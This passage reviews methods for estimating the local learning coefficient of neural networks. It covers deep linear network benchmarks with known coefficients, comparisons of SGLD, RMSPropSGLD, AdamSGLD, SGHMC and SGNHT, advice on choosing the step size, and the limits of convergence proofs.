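The 2005 theorem gives m = 2 for six of Imai's 15 cases and m = 1 for the other nine. On average, the estimates are too low by 0.23 when m = 2 and by 0.09 when m = 1, a difference of 0.14. The formula predicts a difference of 0.14 for 10,000 samples, the size given in Imai's text, and 0.18 for 2,000, the size in the table's caption. Even a perfect sampler would therefore miss λ slightly at solutions where m is above 1.

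### Linear networks as a test at scale

Imai's models have at most a few dozen parameters. Lau and colleagues describe deep linear networks as the most realistic setting in which theoretical coefficients are available for large networks. Aoyagi's formula is almost as easy to compute for 100 million weights as for a hundred. Changing the depth, width and true rank adjusts the degeneracy. Ordinary training code works on these networks, and generating the data from a linear network ensures that some setting of the weights fits the true function exactly, as the theory requires.

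The first version of the paper by Lau and colleagues, posted in 2023, did not include this test. According to Furman and Lau, that version recovered known coefficients only in models with two parameters, although its estimates were also consistent across repeated runs in networks with about 2 million. Furman and Lau introduced the test on linear networks in 2024, and Lau and colleagues included it in the version they published in 2025. Both papers apply it to networks with up to about 100 million parameters.

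Furman and Lau construct each network as follows:

1. Draw the number of layers and the width of each layer at random, from ranges that depend on the intended size of the network.
2. Fill every weight matrix with independent standard normal entries.
3. With probability one half, give a matrix a random rank between zero and the largest rank its shape allows.
4. Generate a dataset from these weights, run SGLD from the same weights and compare the estimate with Aoyagi's λ.

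The estimates follow the theoretical values closely over several orders of magnitude. The main plots use logarithmic axes, which make a 10% error hard to see, but both papers provide linear versions. The test was not blind, since Furman and Lau chose the step size, pull and number of steps separately for each size class, following recommendations they had developed with theoretical values available for comparison.

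Their most important setting is the step size. Too small a step may keep the sampler from spreading out fully, which lowers the estimate, and too large a step makes the sampler unstable. They recommend computing the probability that MALA would accept each step and aiming for an average of 0.90 to 0.95. Their instructions for correcting the step size are reversed, because a low acceptance probability indicates numerical error and the step should then be made smaller. They also discard the losses recorded before their average levels off, and warn that a slow upward drift can still indicate a serious underestimate.

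### Starting from trained weights

In practice, nobody knows the true weights, so Furman and Lau repeated the test at weights found by stochastic gradient descent. Lau and colleagues had worried that this uses the training data twice, once to find w* and once to estimate the LLC there, but Furman and Lau observed no loss of accuracy.

With a single weight matrix, we can calculate the effect, and the trained weights give the better estimate. Let L_n be the negative log-likelihood, ignore the pull, and assume the trained weights ŵ are the least-squares solution. The average of n L_n(w) over the tempered posterior is then n L_n(ŵ) + P/(2β), so the estimate at ŵ is exactly P/2, the correct value. At the true weights, the baseline n L_n is higher by P/2 on average, because ŵ also fits some of the noise. The average estimate there is (P/2)(1 − β), which is 7% too low for a million samples.

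Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate while training a network from very small initial weights. Such a network first learns a low-rank map and then raises the rank in steps, pausing near a saddle point of the loss each time. Drops in the loss coincided with rises in a modified version of the estimate. This is consistent with λ increasing with rank, but it does not test the individual values of λ.

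### The global minimum is only a lower bound

Furman and Lau expected the LLC at their random weights to be close to Aoyagi's global λ but noted that they did not know this for certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that λ is only a lower bound on the LLC at those weights. A correct estimate can therefore look too high when compared with λ. In the 10-10-10 network with W_2 = 0 and W_1 invertible, for example, a perfect estimate of 50 would look a third too high compared with λ = 37.5.

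How often this matters depends on step 3 of the construction. If no matrix has a reduced rank, the product almost surely has rank r equal to the smallest width, and the comparison is exact because the LLC is the same at every solution. The product splits at the narrowest layer into QP, where P is the product of the matrices up to that layer and Q is the product of the rest. Both factors have the largest rank their shapes allow, so small changes in the weights can move P and Q in any direction. Near every solution, the loss is therefore comparable to a sum of r(d_0 + d_L − r) separate squares, and the LLC is half that number.

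When some weight matrices have reduced rank, the LLC at those weights can exceed the global coefficient. Consider four random 10 × 10 matrices W_1 to W_4 with ranks 10, 4, 10 and 7. The product of random matrices with given ranks almost surely has the smallest of those ranks, so r = 4 and the global coefficient is 43.5. Near these weights, W_1 and W_3 stay invertible, so the product W_3 W_2 W_1 can replace W_2 as a block of coordinates. This leaves a network with two matrices of ranks 4 and 7, for which block elimination gives an LLC of 45.5. A perfect estimate of the LLC would therefore appear 5% too high if compared with the global coefficient.

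The LLC equals λ whenever the chosen weights lie on one of the largest pieces of the solution set. The two are therefore equal at every solution where all partial products have rank r. For two random square matrices of width d, they are also equal when the larger of the matrices' ranks is at most r + ⌈(d − r)/2⌉.

This flaw can hide errors as well as create them. The correct LLC is never below λ, while a run that is too short tends to give a low estimate. These two discrepancies can cancel, so a point can lie on the plot's diagonal even when the estimate is wrong. The close agreement over several orders of magnitude is still good evidence that the estimator gives roughly the right size, but detecting errors of a few percent requires an exact target.

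### Generating weights with a known LLC

Hitchcock and Hoogland solve the problem by choosing the ranks first and the numerical weights afterwards. All layers have the same width d, and the procedure is:

1. Draw the number of matrices L and the width d uniformly from the ranges for the size class.
2. Fill the matrices with zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. These are partial permutation matrices, which pass some coordinates on and drop the rest.
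3. Read off the rank of every partial product. No numerical rank calculation is needed, because each rank is the number of coordinates that pass all the way through.
4. Compute the LLC from these ranks.
5. Apply the change-of-basis action with random invertible matrices P_0, …, P_L. This hides the zeros and ones without changing the LLC.

Step 2 has two versions. The version for special points draws r between 0 and d/2 and puts ones in the first r diagonal entries of every matrix. All partial products then have rank r, so the LLC takes its smallest value, λ, which the earlier formula for equal widths gives directly.

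For generic points, they draw a separate rank between 1 and d for each matrix and shuffle its rows and columns. If the product of all the matrices is zero, they start again. "Generic" here means arbitrary, since this procedure can also produce special points. Its points are less degenerate on average, though. They compute the LLC using the search over maximal rank patterns described earlier.

The shuffled matrices can produce kinds of solutions that Furman and Lau's construction almost never does. For example, let W_1 be the 5 × 5 matrix that keeps coordinates 1 to 4 and drops the fifth, and let W_2 be the 5 × 5 matrix that keeps only coordinates 4 and 5. Their ranks are 4 and 2, but their product has rank 1 because both matrices keep only coordinate 4. Random normal matrices with these ranks would almost surely have a product of rank 2. At the constructed weights, the LLC is 11, the global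 λ is 10.5 and P/2 is 25.

The choice of invertible matrices in step 5 does not affect the exact LLC, but it can change the estimate from a sampler that uses one step size for all weights. When Furman and Lau rescaled adjacent layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, they had to adjust the step size for each group of weights to keep the estimate constant. Hitchcock and Hoogland avoid such extremes by setting P_i = U_i S_i V_i, where U_i and V_i are random orthogonal matrices. The diagonal entries of S_i are e^t, with t uniform between −1/2 and 1/2.

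The singular values of every P_i then lie between 0.61 and 1.65. In every partial product of the new weights, the inner changes of basis cancel and leave one at each end, so the nonzero singular values of the product lie between 0.37 and 2.72. This avoids the problem with small singular values described earlier.

### Size classes

The size classes use the following ranges. The last column gives the smallest and largest number of weights that the ranges allow:

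| Class | Matrices L | Width d | Possible number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 2–5 | 5–50 | 50 to 12,500 |
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 | 5,000 to 2.5 million |
| 1M | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | 20,000 to 20 million |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 500,000 to 80 million |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 500,000 to 360 million |

The class names indicate size only roughly, and the classes overlap widely. The four large classes contain only special points, because the search over maximal rank patterns is too slow for networks of that size. The network-flow calculation could extend the test at generic points to larger networks.

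The known values are less certain at generic points because the procedure used to compute them has not been fully proved for three or more matrices. A small, consistent disagreement there would not necessarily mean that the sampler is wrong.

### The multiplicity at special points

The 10-10-10 network with B = 0 has multiplicity 1, so it is a counterexample to Hitchcock and Hoogland's statement that special points have multiplicity greater than 1. For equal widths, Aoyagi's theorem gives m = a(L − a) + 1, where a is the remainder when d − r is divided by L, or L if the division is exact. So m = 1 exactly when L divides d − r.

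Such cases are common in the benchmark. If d − r is equally likely to leave any remainder when divided by L, then 1/L of the special points have m = 1. Averaged over the possible depths, this is about 21% of the points in the 100K class and 8% in the 100M class.

The distinction affects the scores mainly in small networks. With five 5 × 5 matrices and r = 1, λ is 9.5 and the multiplicity m is 5. For a million samples, the correction (m − 1)/log(nβ) is 0.36, which alone would lower a perfect sampler's score by about 4%. With 40 matrices of width 1,000 and r = 500, m is 401 and the correction is about 36, but λ is 439,065, so the score would change by less than 0.01%.

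## Comparing samplers on the tests, and what a good score shows

Hitchcock and Hoogland used their linear networks to compare five samplers. All five start at weights with a known LLC and supply samples to the same estimator, so the comparison shows how the choice of sampler affects the estimate.

Their paper has two versions with different tests. In the first, they drew the layer widths at random, as Furman and Lau did, and compared every estimate with Aoyagi's global λ. If their code used the misprinted condition on S, some of those λ values were wrong. The comparison below comes from the revised version, where they gave all layers the same width and calculated the LLC at the starting weights.

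### The five samplers and their settings

- SGLD uses one step size for every weight.
- RMSPropSGLD, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2016, divides each weight's step size by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient.
- AdamSGLD, from Kim and colleagues in 2020, does the same and also replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients.
- SGHMC (stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo), from Chen and colleagues in 2014, gives the weights a velocity, which friction slows and random noise renews.
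- SGNHT (stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat), from Ding and colleagues in 2014, adjusts the friction during the run to keep the average speed at the right level.

Hitchcock and Hoogland ran each sampler on 100 networks per size class, with n = 10^6, β = 1/log n, γ = 1 and batches of 500. Each run was a single chain of 50,000 steps, and they averaged the loss over the last 5,000. In the first version, 100 runs took about 7 GPU hours for the 100M class and 0.9 for the 100K class.

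The published pseudocode for SGHMC and SGNHT halves the gradient term but leaves the noise at full strength. Code that copies it literally would sample at half the intended β and roughly double the estimate. The good results of these two samplers suggest that the code used in the tests is correct.

The single-batch baseline also adds sampling noise to the estimate. In the first version, each output has noise of variance 1/4, which would give the estimate a standard deviation of about 1,145√d at width d. For width 1,750, the middle of the 100M class, this is about 48,000, or 4% of a typical λ. For two 25 × 25 matrices with true rank 6, it is about 5,700, while λ is only 267.5. Hitchcock and Hoogland could not have detected mild biases in small networks with this much noise, so their runs on those networks probably used a less noisy baseline or outputs without noise. Evaluating both losses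 on the same batches removes most of the sampling noise.

Noise also affects estimators that use the variance of the loss instead of a baseline. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) tests this on the losses u² and u²v², both with λ = 1/2, after adding a hidden constant and random evaluation noise. Only the noise changes the variance. With the paper's scale factor of 10^4 in place of nβ, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 would add 1 to an uncorrected estimate.

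### Results at special points in large networks

The main score is the relative error, (λ̂ − λ)/λ, averaged over the networks in a class. One appendix writes the difference as λ − λ̂, which would reverse the sign. Hitchcock and Hoogland also report the spread of the relative error and the share of runs that ended in NaN ("not a number", the result of a numerical failure). They plot these results but don't give a table of error sizes.

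All five samplers reached a mean relative error near zero at some step size. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because estimates tend to be too low at small step sizes and too high at large ones, so the mean error has to cross zero somewhere in between. Small errors across a wide range of step sizes are more convincing, and RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD had the widest ranges. They also combined low mean error with low spread better than the other samplers did.

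For plain SGLD, many runs diverged at the step sizes where the mean error was close to zero. The mean at those step sizes includes only the runs that did not diverge.

The two adaptive samplers have a clear advantage on networks in the 1M and 10M size classes, a narrower one in the 100M class and an uncertain one in the 100K class. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on the scale of the problem.

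A calculation for one direction shows why plain SGLD is hard to tune. Suppose that the loss is hu², ignore the pull and the minibatch noise, and let a = εnβh, where ε is the step size. Each step multiplies u by 1 − a and adds noise of variance ε. The direction's contribution to the estimate then settles at

1/(2 − a)

instead of 1/2, after a number of steps proportional to 1/a. A steep direction with a = 0.4 contributes 0.625, which is 25% too much. In the same run, a direction with 100,000 times less curvature reaches only about a third of its correct contribution within 50,000 steps. The two errors can partly cancel in the total.

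*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator to reinforcement learning. It notes that the SGLD-based estimator is probably biased even with unlimited data, by an amount that depends on the step size, and asks whether the bias can be quantified. The formula above quantifies it in a quadratic direction, but the question remains open where the loss is flatter than quadratic.

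Separate step sizes for each weight can't fully solve the problem in these networks, because the random change of basis mixes steep and flat directions, so a typical weight affects both. Part of the adaptive samplers' advantage probably comes simply from adjusting the step size to each network. Each plotted step size is used on 100 different networks, and dividing by the typical gradient rescales it for each one.

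### How often the ranking is right

Many studies track how the LLC changes during training, so the order of the estimates matters more than their exact values. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore measure the share of network pairs that a sampler ranks correctly. In large networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did well over a wider range of step sizes. Their rankings became reliable at smaller steps than their absolute values did, which makes sense if a small step lowers all the estimates by similar proportions.

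This test is easy in one respect, because the networks in a class differ greatly in size. At special points in the 100M class, λ lies between about 0.26d² and 0.47d². Ranking the networks by width would therefore correctly order every pair in which one network is at least 36% wider than the other, which is more than 60% of pairs. A high score doesn't show that a sampler can rank two checkpoints of the same network whose LLCs differ by 2%.

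### Special and generic points in small networks

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared special and generic points in networks of widths 5 to 50. They chose each sampler's step size by its average accuracy, so these are results for a well-tuned sampler:

| Sampler | Special points | Generic points |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Estimates too low, with more spread | Similar to SGHMC and SGNHT |
| RMSPropSGLD | Slightly too high at most, with more spread | Consistently too high, with less spread |
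| AdamSGLD | Slightly too high at most, with more spread | Consistently too high, with less spread |
| SGHMC | Accurate, with more spread | Accurate and more precise |
| SGNHT | Accurate, with more spread | Accurate and more precise |

SGHMC and SGNHT performed best overall at this size. At special points, the adaptive samplers overtake them as the networks grow. Nobody knows whether the same happens at generic points, which the benchmark covers only in small networks.

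Increasing the step size did little to correct plain SGLD's underestimates at special points and caused more numerical failures. The likely reason is that the loss is extremely flat around these points. For example, in a chain of L single weights that all start at zero, the loss is proportional to the product of the squared weights. The sampler must drift some distance before the loss rises noticeably, while steep directions elsewhere in the network limit its step size. If those directions have h = 1, the drift takes about (nβ)^(1 − 1/L)/a steps. With a = 0.1, this is about 2,700 steps for two weights and about 77,000 for five, which is longer than the benchmark's runs.

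Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the adaptive samplers' overestimates at generic points. The gap in the proof of the correct values can't be the cause, because an error there would make the estimates look too low.

One possible cause is the adaptation itself. *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods* (Rensmeyer and Niggemann, 2025) studies samplers that adjust their step sizes in this way. For most of them, a simple fix that requires more computation restores convergence to the correct distribution, which implies that the unmodified versions can converge to the wrong one.

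To see how this could raise an estimate, suppose that the step size at u is εG(u). If the sampler makes no correction for changes in G, then for small ε it draws from a density proportional to

e^(−U(u)) / G(u),

where U is nβ times the loss. It therefore spends too much time where its steps are small. RMSPropSGLD takes small steps where gradients are large, which is usually where the loss is higher. In the extreme case where the running average remembers only the latest exact gradient, a direction with loss hu² would contribute 1 instead of 1/2. A longer memory weakens the effect. This accounts for the direction of the error but not for why it is stronger at generic points.

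### Choosing a step size without a known answer

For an ordinary network, there is no true value to tune against. The results suggest this procedure:

1. Calibrate the sampler on linear networks of similar size, at special points and, if the size allows, at generic ones.
2. On the real network, try step sizes that increase by a factor of about three. Keep nβ, γ and the batch size fixed, and run several chains at each step size.
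3. Reject any step size that produces NaN values, large spikes in the loss or estimates above P/2.
4. Among the remaining step sizes, look for a range over which the estimate hardly changes.
5. Repeat one run from that range with many more steps. If the estimate rises, the original run was too short.

The checks in step 3 work best with RMSPropSGLD. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above P/2 and its loss spikes sharply. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider this sudden failure an advantage because it can be detected without knowing the true learning coefficient. AdamSGLD degrades gradually, and its loss doesn't clearly show that the step size is too large.

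P/2 is a loose upper bound on λ. For a network of 40 matrices with width 1,000 and true rank 500, P/2 is 20 million and λ is 439,065, so an estimate could be 45 times too high and still fall below the bound. For linear networks, d_0 d_L/2 is a much tighter upper bound, equal to 500,000 in this example.

A negative estimate is another warning sign. It can occur if training stopped early, if the sampler reached a lower minimum or if the baseline is noisy. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the estimate must be positive because training ends at a local minimum of the sample loss, but this argument does not cover those cases. The paper uses the No-U-Turn sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets its trajectory lengths automatically. Hitchcock and Hoogland's comparison does not include this sampler.

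In a language model, an estimate can also be wrong because sampling has ruined the model's predictions. A model that guesses uniformly among V tokens has a loss of log V. If the perturbed model's loss has reached log V, the estimate is nβ times the difference between log V and the original loss, and does not measure the geometry near the trained weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compares the perturbed model's loss with log V, adjusted for the share of tokens that it scores. The paper calls its measurement a "finite SGLD response" and describes its sampling regime as nonlocal.

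That study also shows a problem with relying on relative changes. It compares the response with a separate probe of 144 model components over 148 checkpoints, controlling for the original loss, weight scale and training step. The median association is 0.46 for the levels of the two measures but only 0.02 for their changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Noise in either measure could explain the difference. Even so, agreement over all of training does not justify interpreting every small rise or fall.

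To compare checkpoints, we should keep all the sampler's settings fixed, but this doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The bias in a quadratic direction depends on its curvature h, which can change during training, so a fixed step size can create an apparent trend. Repeating the comparison at two step sizes helps detect this. An estimate's absolute accuracy matters when we compare it with a theoretical value, with P/2 or with an estimate from a different sampler.

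### The transformer check

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had four attention-only layers with eight heads each and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They trained it for 75,000 steps on a filtered version of the Pile, a large text dataset. They plot results for the second head in the third layer. For these, they varied only that head's weights during sampling and estimated the LLC at several checkpoints, using step sizes of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003.

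RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves across these step sizes, with fewer spikes in the loss. When the step size was too large, it failed with NaN values. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that plain SGLD might instead give plausible but inaccurate results.

The correct LLC of this head is unknown, so the check measures stability, not accuracy. A sampler whose estimates were always 20% too high would pass it. In small linear networks, RMSPropSGLD did give estimates that were precise but consistently too high.

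### What linear networks leave out

In a linear network, λ is always half the codimension of the solution set. Other models can be more degenerate, with λ below half the codimension, as in the earlier example of the loss w_1² w_2⁴. An estimator could therefore do well on every linear network and still fail on these models. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that linear networks are only one class of degenerate models and call for a wider set of tests.

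Their appendix describes several kinds of degeneracy that need nonlinear units. If a ReLU unit's bias is so low that the unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights have no effect on the loss. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. The first degeneracy depends on the data as well as the weights, since a new input could activate the unit.

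The tests also use equal widths, start at exact solutions and generate the data from a network of the same form as the model. Real data may not come from any setting of the model's weights, and training may stop before it reaches a minimum. Furman and Lau's runs from trained weights partly address these differences, but only for linear networks.

Two papers from 2026 offer other test cases. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives an algorithm that finds the exact local coefficient of any polynomial in two variables, with an explicit bound on the number of steps. These polynomials can be far more degenerate than the losses of linear networks, but two parameters are too few to test a sampler at scale. *Symmetries and Singularities* derives exact LLCs at solutions where the unused columns of two weight matrices are zero, and suggests checking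 the SGLD estimator against them.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives an upper bound for checking estimates. An estimate well above the bound must be wrong, but one below it could still be too high or too low.

### Why standard convergence proofs do not apply

The standard proofs that SGLD converges limit the gradient's growth in one of two ways, and linear networks with two or more matrices violate both limits. One group of proofs requires a constant C and a function V with bounded second derivatives such that

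‖∇V(w)‖² + ‖∇ log π(w)‖² ≤ C V(w)

for all weights w, where π is the density that the sampler targets. A function with bounded second derivatives grows at most like the square of the distance from the origin. The loss has degree 2L, so its squared gradient grows like the power 4L − 2 in some directions, and the condition can only hold for L = 1. A second group of proofs assumes that the gradient changes at no more than a fixed rate, which also restricts L to 1.

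How fast the gradient grows far from a solution is separate from how flat the loss is near it, although Hitchcock and Hoogland attribute the fast growth to degenerate critical points. The loss u² + u⁴ has a non-degenerate minimum and a gradient that grows cubically, while u⁴/(1 + u²) has a degenerate minimum and a gradient that grows only linearly. Controlling the growth would therefore remove the obstacle to these proofs, but it would not show that a sampler estimates the LLC accurately in a reasonable number of steps.

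They respond to the missing guarantees by arguing that local sampling works in practice. Even if a theorem shows that a chain diverges in the long run, a run of 50,000 steps can still give a useful average. They describe this success as an open theoretical problem. A proof for weights confined to a compact region would not explain it, because their samplers are not confined to one. For them, the central question is what determines the region that a chain explores in practice.
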